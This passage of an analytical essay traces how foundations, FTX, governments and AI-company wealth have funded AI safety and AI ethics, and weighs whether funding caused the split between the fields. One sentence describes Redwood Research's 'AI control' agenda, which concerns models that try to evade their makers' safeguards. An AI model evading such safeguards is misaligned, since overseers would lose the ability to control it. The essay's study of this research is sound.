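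Several of the fund's grantees outlasted it. The FAccT conference still meets every year, and AI Now and Data & Society still work on the social effects of AI. In May 2026, a new coalition called Humanity AI gave $500,000 to AI Now and $3 million to a project led by Data & Society. However, the two institutes have never had to manage without the group of foundations behind the coalition. One founding partner, the Omidyar Network, had put $10 million into the earlier fund, and two others, Ford and MacArthur, had supported Data & Society since 2014.

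The fund's other donors gave together for five years but did not form a lasting coalition. In 2023 the Knight Foundation announced a $30 million institute on ethical technology at Georgetown University, where Open Philanthropy had launched its own policy centre four years earlier. Reid Hoffman paid for research centres at Stanford and Toronto and spoke of AI giving everyone a medical assistant and a tutor.

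### A new institute for a researcher who left Google

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to study how AI harms marginalised groups, "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence". The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that DAIR started with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center.

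Gebru lost a company's support but continued her research agenda because foundations were willing to fund it. Three of the five funders had belonged to the NetGain Partnership of 2015. By 2021 those three had years of experience with this kind of research, and their staff knew the people doing it. This is one way a funder's early interest in a field can lead to more funding later. But Gebru was also famous by then, partly for her research with Joy Buolamwini on racial and gender bias in facial recognition, so she might have found other donors anyway.

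DAIR received another $500,000 in 2026 from Humanity AI, a coalition that includes its earlier donors MacArthur, Ford and Kapor. DAIR's survival, like AI Now's, therefore shows that its donors were loyal, but it is much weaker evidence that the institute could survive without them.

### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety lost funding more suddenly. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. In about six months it gave at least $18.7 million to named AI safety projects, and perhaps $32 million in all. When FTX collapsed in November, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money.

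Redwood Research, a technical group in Berkeley, was among the most exposed. In July 2022 the Future Fund had given it $6.6 million, 38 per cent of the $17.3 million it received from FTX and Open Philanthropy that year. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it only $5.3 million. Even so, by the end of 2023 Redwood had set out a research programme on "AI control", which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it tries to evade its makers' safeguards. Companies and government institutes have since taken up the subject.

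The field had other donors with similar concerns. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, raised its grants from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, then cut them to $24 million in 2024. The 2023 increase was larger than the known FTX grants, and its timing suggests Tallinn was partly filling the gap FTX left, though he may have planned to give more anyway.

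FTX began funding the field late, so its collapse is weak evidence of what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had withdrawn. Most of FTX's grantees shared a framing that had attracted several rich donors by 2022. In 2014, when MIRI depended on a few donors, losing one might have ended much of the field.

### The closing of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024. The university's philosophy faculty, which FHI belonged to, had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. According to FHI, a shortage of donors was not the reason for the closure. Donors had given the institute much of its freedom to study unusual questions, but they could not stop Oxford from closing it.

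The people at FHI did better than the institute itself. The Centre for the Governance of AI had left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. Owain Evans, who won a grant in the 2015 competition while at FHI, now leads a group in Berkeley that runs experiments on language models. Nick Bostrom carried on with a small nonprofit of his own.

FHI's style of work fared worse. Broad philosophical study of humanity's future, which its researchers called macrostrategy, was central to AI safety in 2014 but a minor part of it by 2024. Work on the mathematics of idealised agents also declined. MIRI, which had specialised in it, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024 without having solved the problems it had been working on. The early institutions passed on their concern about losing control of AI far more successfully than their methods of studying it.

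### What a 2026 dataset counts

A dataset of 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026 gives a rough picture of these changes. It records foundings, papers, closures and grants, with a source for each. Its 79 itemised grants total about $764 million, though some combine many payments or are a government programme's whole budget. The table divides the grants by period. The figure for 2020 and 2021 is the total minus the other three periods.

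| Period | Itemised money for AI safety | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | $128 million | $21 million |
| 2020–2021 | $59 million | $29 million |
| 2022–2023 | $242 million | $121 million |
| 2024 to mid-2026 | $335 million | $134 million |

Nearly all the money before 2023 came from philanthropy. The dataset's compiler concludes that governments "quietly overtook" philanthropy around that year. Over the whole period, foundations and individual donors supplied $415 million, governments $339 million and a fund backed by AI companies $9 million. Britain supplied $233 million of the government money, split between its safety institute and the Safeguarded AI programme at its Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Canada, the United States, Australia and the European Union supplied the rest.

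Governments may have briefly been ahead of philanthropic funders. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for its AI taskforce, while Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million for AI safety. The British announcement probably makes up half of the dataset's total for 2022 and 2023. But it was a multi-year budget, as were other government entries. Canada's C$50 million covers five years, and Australia's A$29.9 million covers four.

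The dataset also misses most of what the largest foundation gave later. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The total of $519 million is more than 1.5 times what the dataset records from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026. Governments had become important funders by then, but the evidence does not show that they had permanently overtaken philanthropy.

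Government funding was also partly linked to the early donors. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to a $20 million programme on safe machine learning at the US National Science Foundation. People also moved from government to donor-funded work. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the British institute.

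### From philosophy to experiments

Work on foundations and strategy, which includes philosophy, forecasting and the theory of idealised agents, fell from 67 per cent of the dataset's events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety research rose to about 60 per cent. The 67 per cent represents only six of nine events, so the exact size of the fall means little. The compiler also warns that event counts depend on how much was recorded, and that the years since 2024 are covered most thoroughly. Still, what happened to FHI and MIRI also suggests that foundations and strategy work declined.

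Counts of preprints also support the change, though they depend on search terms that the compiler widened several times. The most reliable count, which includes each safety paper only once, rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from 69 to 657 over the same years, yet the dataset lists only about $1 million in grants for the subject. This is probably in large part because companies such as Anthropic pay their own researchers to do this work, and a list of grants leaves out those salaries.

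Training AI on human feedback is the clearest example of how an early agenda can stop depending on its donors. Paul Christiano had a $50,000 grant for related work in 2015, and in 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a program could learn a task from people's judgements of its behaviour. Companies later found that the method made chatbots much more useful, and adopted it for their own reasons, as hospitals had adopted bioethics. Preprints on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and most of the people writing them were doing ordinary machine learning. As the method spread, it largely stopped being a safety subject, so its success did not make the safety community any less dependent on philanthropy.

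### Coefficient Giving's billion dollars

Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and committed $352 million of it in August. That one year's giving would exceed everything the dataset itemises since 2005. The head of its work on AI and biosecurity gave two main reasons: transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and grantees needed time to grow before money came from new donors, who might soon enter the field.

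Most of the grants it describes follow the framing of 2016. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years, which would have been hard to imagine after the loss of FTX's money. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Faster decisions suit a donor who thinks time is short, but they also give more weight to people a grantmaker already knows and trusts.

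Coefficient Giving has also offered to fund AI work outside catastrophic risk. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving's call for research and policy work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. In 2016 Karnofsky had listed job losses and inequality among the problems Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on. The new call offers $10–30 million, at most 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

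Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably provides a shrinking share of the field's philanthropy, even as its spending grows. It supplied more than 80 per cent of the main early safety grants. Rough estimates put its share at about 70 per cent of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 and a little over half of what donors expected to give in 2026. The next largest donor, Longview Philanthropy, advises rich people on their giving and might direct $350 million in 2026. Several of these figures are guesses, and Longview's was calculated by doubling a half-year total.

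### Ten foundations and a public interest in AI

On the ethics side, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network had supported early work on the social effects of technology. The other six, including Mellon and Lumina, brought older interests in the arts, education and work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) described their aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over the technology.

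The MacArthur Foundation lists five priorities for the coalition: democracy, education, culture, work and security. The announcement does not mention the loss of control over advanced AI, even under security, which might seem to overlap with AI safety. It mentions risks to national security, but its examples under the security heading are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit, which were already among the concerns of the Ethics and Governance fund in 2017.

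Humanity AI gave out its first $8 million in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten awards of $500,000, including those to AI Now and DAIR, and the $3 million for Data & Society's project, which will hold meetings in public libraries about how communities could direct the use of AI. Humanity AI set aside another $10 million for an open competition limited to education, work and the arts. When the competition opened in September, Humanity AI (2026) invited community groups that had not seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI. Humanity AI has a broader idea of who should take part than the Ethics and Governance fund, which gave 80 per cent of its money to universities.

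The coalition has promised an average of $100 million a year, about a tenth of Coefficient Giving's expected commitments to AI safety in 2026. The gap was much smaller in the 2010s, when the main safety grants came to about one and a half times the main ethics grants, or somewhat more including the money for Georgetown's policy centre. The comparison is imperfect because other foundations also support AI ethics, and some of the $500 million may be money the ten would have given to similar causes anyway. But these problems don't easily explain a tenfold difference.

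### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and raised about $137 million in donations in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Musk gave roughly a third, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant would account for about a fifth. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors, because training large models cost more than donors would give. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on controlling superintelligence, but disbanded the team ten months later. Karnofsky's board seat and three years of general support did not permanently set OpenAI's priorities.

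OpenAI's nonprofit is now a donor itself. It became the OpenAI Foundation after another restructuring in 2025, and its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away only about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience. Part of this money counts towards an earlier promise of $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience.

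The resilience programme covers subjects on both sides of the old division between AI ethics and AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the programme, names four subjects for its first grants in *Resilience in the age of AI*: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. He writes that OpenAI's early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but he now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". The foundation was completing more than $130 million in resilience grants when he wrote.

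Its other programmes are further from catastrophic risk. The newsletter Sources reports $250 million for research on AI and the economy. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local charities, arts groups and news organisations, which can spend it as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products. A researcher who studies job losses can now get more money from a foundation with roots in AI safety than from many older foundations that focus on work and inequality.

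However, the programme leaves out much of AI ethics. Its four resilience subjects do not include discrimination by automated systems or the power that companies and governments gain by using them. The foundation also depends on the value of OpenAI, whose products its grantees may need to criticise. It could fund honest research on chatbots and children, but an institute that wanted to challenge OpenAI's market power would have good reason to seek funding elsewhere.

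The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* presents the foundation's hiring of Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving as notable, given effective altruism's concern with catastrophic AI risk. The link is weaker than it sounds, because Trefethen had managed science and health grants and now runs the foundation's programme on disease.

### Donors who own part of the industry

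Anthropic may soon produce another group of very large donors. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, Fortune reported when the company filed to go public in October 2026. The pledges do not determine which causes will receive the money, but the founders have old ties to the AI safety side. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were among the advisers who helped Karnofsky choose catastrophic risk in 2016. Coefficient Giving is already helping its grantees grow so that they can use new donors' money well. If the founders look for organisations able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety, most of the candidates will be ones Coefficient Giving built up.

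The table compares where the newest money is meant to go.

| Donor | Sum | Main subjects | Relation to the old division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Technical safety, security and field-building | Follows the safety side |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, culture, work and security | Follows the ethics side |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in a year | Disease, jobs, resilience and communities | Crosses it |
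| Anthropic's co-founders | 80 per cent of their equity | Undecided | Unknown |

These donors also differ in where their money comes from, and some people in AI ethics care about that as much as about the subject of a grant. Gebru founded DAIR to escape the influence of technology companies, and Humanity AI wants to reduce that influence, while the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders owe their wealth to such companies. But this division is no clearer than the old one. The Omidyar Network, a founding partner of Humanity AI, took an ownership stake in Anthropic in 2024, saying it wanted to help the company keep its ethical commitments. The Omidyar Network and Open Philanthropy have also both funded EleutherAI, a small nonprofit that studies how AI systems make decisions and publishes its models for anyone to examine. Its head, Stella Biderman, says foundations now ask her how they can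 be sure she won't "pull an OpenAI".

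## Did the funders cause the split, or did it have other causes?

The funders probably widened the split between AI ethics and AI safety, but they did not start it. Before most of the large grants, researchers already disagreed in public about which dangers mattered, and they came from disciplines with different ideas of what counts as evidence. Technology companies also paid for much of the research. Many people in AI ethics object to the values and social make-up of AI safety, and a change in funding alone would not alter those.

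### The case for blaming the funders

Both communities were tiny in 2014, and within five years each had its own centres, meetings and donors. The two sets of donors had few main recipients in common, and the wording of their grants led researchers towards different problems. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy prioritised the risks of far more capable AI, while the Ethics and Governance fund wanted people from many disciplines to work on systems already in use.

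The blogger bradleclerc makes this case most bluntly in *Closing the Gap*. He imagines a researcher who wants to examine a language model's inner workings to learn how it encodes racial bias. Safety donors don't ask for work on racial justice, and ethics donors' staff can't judge the technical method, so she has to play down half of her project or give it up. He also points out that criticizing the other side helps researchers appeal for money. An ethics researcher who says that talk of extinction diverts resources is giving the MacArthur Foundation a reason to fund her, and a safety researcher who calls ethics work vague is appealing to Open Philanthropy. Donors will reward these arguments even if the researchers are sincere.

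This plausibly explains how a split lasts, but not how this one began. bradleclerc also cites no rejected proposals, and he goes too far in claiming that there is no money for joint work. The Leverhulme Centre worked on both subjects from the start, and the Omidyar Network and Open Philanthropy have both funded EleutherAI.

### The public quarrel of 2016

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in a New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, that warnings about superintelligence from Musk, Bostrom and others had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from the discrimination that algorithms might already be making worse at work, at home and in the courts.

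Open Philanthropy made its first grants to MIRI and the Berkeley centre two months after Crawford's essay, and the Ethics and Governance fund and the AI Now Institute both date from 2017, so none of that money can have started the quarrel. Musk's $10 million could have, because he pledged it 17 months before the essay and Crawford was complaining partly about the money. A grant can therefore divide researchers without changing anyone's work, if those who receive nothing begin to define their subject in opposition to the funded one.

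In the summer of 2016, the White House co-hosted four public workshops on AI. Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016) lists law and governance in Seattle, social good in Washington, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and social and economic effects in New York. Safety and social effects therefore had separate meetings with separate hosts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle driving through roadworks on a rainy night. The New York themes, according to Silicon Valley Robotics (2016), were inequality, labour, financial markets, health care and ethics over the next five to ten years. *Upcoming workshops on future of AI* (2016), a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, described only the Pittsburgh workshop as particularly relevant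 to its readers.

The separation was far from complete. Asaro and Veloso, who both had grants from the Future of Life Institute, took part in New York, and the Pittsburgh organisers were more interested in reliable engineering than in superintelligence. The White House also treated the two sets of concerns as compatible. Its report that October concluded that fears of superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the best way to prepare for such risks was to address present problems of security, privacy and safety while investing in research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI, which quotes the report at length in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), called this result "very promising".

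Crawford and Calo (2016), who had helped to organise the workshops, published a much more critical article in *Nature* the same week. They argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed way to measure those systems' long-term effects. They called existing approaches valuable but insufficient. These included following industry best practice, designing for users' values, and thought experiments about superintelligence. They wanted to add "social-systems analysis", which would draw on philosophy, law, sociology, anthropology and other disciplines to study a system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation.

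Crawford and Calo ended by asking governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in such work. Three months later, the donors of the Ethics and Governance fund announced a similar list of disciplines. The donors had probably begun planning before the article appeared, so it may not have influenced them. But the researchers published their framing before the fund existed, so it is hard to argue that they got it from the fund.

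The two sides could already interpret the same research differently. Crawford and Calo cited a "red button" for stopping a system that seems to be getting out of control as an example of a company taking basic steps to avoid criticism. Bostrom's institute had worked on the idea with DeepMind. In a response to the White House that MIRI reprinted, the institute presented the work as a way to halt even highly capable systems in an emergency.

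The quarrel of 2016 involved only some of the people who cared about the dangers of AI, and others still worked on both ethics and safety. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) covered bias, job losses, legal liability and an arms race in autonomous weapons, and also warned that an intelligent system might behave in dangerous ways that nobody had foreseen. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it also called for urgent research on making AI safer.

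### Different ideas of evidence

One of Crawford and Calo's examples shows how disciplines can disagree about what to study. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases, but it recommended sending home patients with asthma, which makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care.

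An engineer can find and correct this error by inspecting the model. Crawford and Calo would also use interviews and documents to examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that had shaped the records. Researchers can't use either method on a machine that nobody has built. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar contrast between models that assign probabilities to risks and accounts that trace harm to social structures. They add that researchers argue over who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics.

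Bo and colleagues found signs of this divide when they surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Nearly everyone valued studies of people, but technical researchers tended to value them less than others did, and collaborated across disciplines less often. Many of the technical interviewees were themselves unhappy with their field's habit of reducing a complicated harm to one number. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric".

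Bo and her colleagues found most of their participants through a conference that deliberately mixes disciplines. Its attendees are probably more open to other methods than most researchers, so the survey may understate the divide. The survey also found that a lack of time, funding and access to participants was the main barrier to studying people, so money and method are hard to separate.

The disciplines are much older than the grants, so their differences help explain why the communities started apart, but not why computer scientists ended up on both sides. FAT/ML began at a machine-learning conference, and computer scientists won most of the technical grants in the Future of Life Institute's competition. Donors may have turned a difference between disciplines into one between communities by funding doctoral students in machine learning on the safety side and social scientists on the ethics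 side.

### Company money

Foundations were never the only source of money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if the professor had published at least one paper on ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020. "Any tie" in the table includes money received as a student and any past job at one of these companies, even an internship.

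| Professors | Direct company funding | Any tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out professors whose funding was unknown, including 16 of the 49 in AI ethics. The share in AI ethics with direct company funding would be 39 per cent if none of those 16 had it, and 71 per cent if all of them did. The ethics professors were also no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, so the figures show that company money was normal in AI, but not that companies singled out ethics.

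Abdalla and Abdalla argue that long contact with a company can lead a researcher to share its view that social problems have technical solutions. They do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone. They did not compare the research of funded and unfunded professors, so their counts can't test whether contact has this effect. They also warn that the four elite universities they studied may not resemble other universities.

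Companies often funded conferences too. Google sponsored FAccT's first three meetings, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored two of them. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that such ties made the conference less willing to confront the companies. Their main example is an audit that the conference published in 2021. It examined Pymetrics, a firm that sells software for screening job applicants.

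Pymetrics helped pay for the audit and set its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the firm, including its chief executive. The auditors checked whether the software met an American guideline on discrimination, the four-fifths rule. If 50 per cent of men pass a screening test, at least 40 per cent of women must pass it. The software met the rule, and Pymetrics then advertised the software as "independently audited". The auditors had not asked whether the rule was a good definition of fairness, or whether employers should use such software at all.

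The auditors disclosed these ties in the paper, and Young and colleagues accept that an independent team might have reached the same result. One paper also can't show how often such conflicts affected what FAccT published. But others shared the worry. When Laufer and colleagues surveyed 60 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), industry influence was a major theme. One participant warned against giving company researchers key positions at the conference.

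Company money explains the split between AI ethics and AI safety less well, because it reached both. DeepMind and OpenAI sponsored FAccT in 2021, and both companies employed safety researchers. Google and Microsoft supported the 2016 New York workshop, where the speakers included Crawford from Microsoft and Whittaker from Google, according to Fortune (2016). The two communities stayed apart despite sharing a source of money, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that separate donors divided them. Company money better explains a dispute within AI ethics between researchers who work with companies and those who think doing so compromises the field.

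### Values and social identity

Crawford also used her 2016 essay to object to who was speaking. In its closing passage, which Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the loudest voices in the debate on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that people who faced bias were already under threat. Her objection was about who decides which dangers matter, so a grant to AI ethics would not answer it.

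Some critics reject the goal of AI development that many people in AI safety take for granted. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) opposes the attempt to build autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields. It argues that this attempt tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite, and it favors AI that helps people create and cooperate. Its seven authors included Crawford, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu and the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, so the objection was not confined to people ethics donors had funded.

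Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, objected to both the values and the funding behind AI safety. According to bradleclerc's summary of her *Wired* essay, she described AI safety as an ideological redirection of resources, in which technology billionaires fund effective altruist institutions that then support alignment research. He also places her among critics who think safety tests let AI companies claim to have passed while present harms continue. Bo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gebru and Émile Torres among works critical of AI safety's ties to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in moral decisions now. These critics say the ties have made the field ideologically uniform and shut out outsiders.

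If Gebru is right, values and funding are parts of the same cause, because rich donors' values decide which research grows. But the disagreement about values would exist without the donors. Philosophers have long debated whether to count people who have not been born yet, and Karnofsky's ranking of philanthropic causes depended partly on the answer.

People who fear extinction often reply that AI can cause harm now and still threaten humanity later. The article *Can Humanity Survive AI* gives the example of Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed a public statement on the risk of extinction and has also researched algorithmic bias and reviews papers for the main AI ethics conference. His career shows that one person can hold both concerns, but not how common this is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the lack of communication between the fields helps stereotypes persist, such as that all safety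 researchers are committed longtermists or that ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

In December 2025, Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* still made the argument about who is speaking, tracing the idea of superintelligence to "particular corridors of power" rather than to scientific consensus. That origin may explain why the idea spread, but it does not show whether the danger is real.

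### Does worry about extinction take attention from present harms?

Crawford's charge of distraction became much more common after ChatGPT appeared. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that editorial. For years, people on both sides argued about the charge without testing it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated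 how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how large their impact would be.

The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. The last column is a p-value adjusted for the large number of tests. Researchers usually rule out chance only when it is below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p |
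|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
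| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them worry less about immediate harms. The only result that supports the distraction claim is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which did not recur in the larger third study. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

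*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is a fair reading for public opinion shortly after people see headlines, but the experiments did not test grants. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a donor with $10 million who spends $8 million on controlling advanced AI has only $2 million left for work on discrimination. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank harms, which is closer to dividing a budget, but their main results come from the ratings. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from working for years at a foundation where most colleagues share one view of the problem.

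Whether a safety grant takes money from AI ethics depends on what the donor would have funded instead. Open Philanthropy looked for neglected problems with enormous stakes, so without AI risk it would probably have spent most of the money on other problems of that kind. Reid Hoffman's safety grants are more likely to have competed with AI ethics, because he gave to both OpenAI and the Ethics and Governance fund. The older foundations continued to support AI ethics after the 2023 warnings that AI could cause extinction, and ten of them launched Humanity AI two years later. Without those warnings, they might have promised it more money, or they might have promised less because AI would have been a less prominent subject.

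Officials' time is also limited, and critics of the Bletchley summit had a better case on this point, because a two-day meeting focused on catastrophe leaves less time for other issues.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that talk of extinction doesn't hold the public's attention well and has not produced lasting public action. They say concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms, though they could do so without sharing grants with AI ethics groups.

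### Separating the causes

These causes can reinforce one another, so to tell them apart a historian would need cases in which only one of them differs.

| Possible cause | What it explains | What it fails to explain | Evidence that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders' framings and choices | Why separate centres and fellowships grew so quickly after 2015 | Why the quarrel began before most of the large grants, and why some donors paid for both sides | Rejected proposals, and the later work of applicants who narrowly missed a grant |
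| Early disagreement about priorities | Why the two sides were arguing in public by 2016 | Why joint projects such as the Leverhulme Centre did not become the norm | Letters, mailing lists and citations from before January 2015 |
| Disciplines | Why the communities use different methods | Why computer scientists work on both sides | Researchers with the same training but different funders |
| Company money | Why some ethics researchers distrust others in their own field | Why communities with money from the same companies stayed apart | Researchers' topics before and after a company grant, compared with those of unfunded colleagues |
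| Values and social identity | Why the quarrel has outlasted changes of donor | Why some researchers, such as Bowman, work on both subjects | Surveys of students' values before they choose a field or receive a grant |
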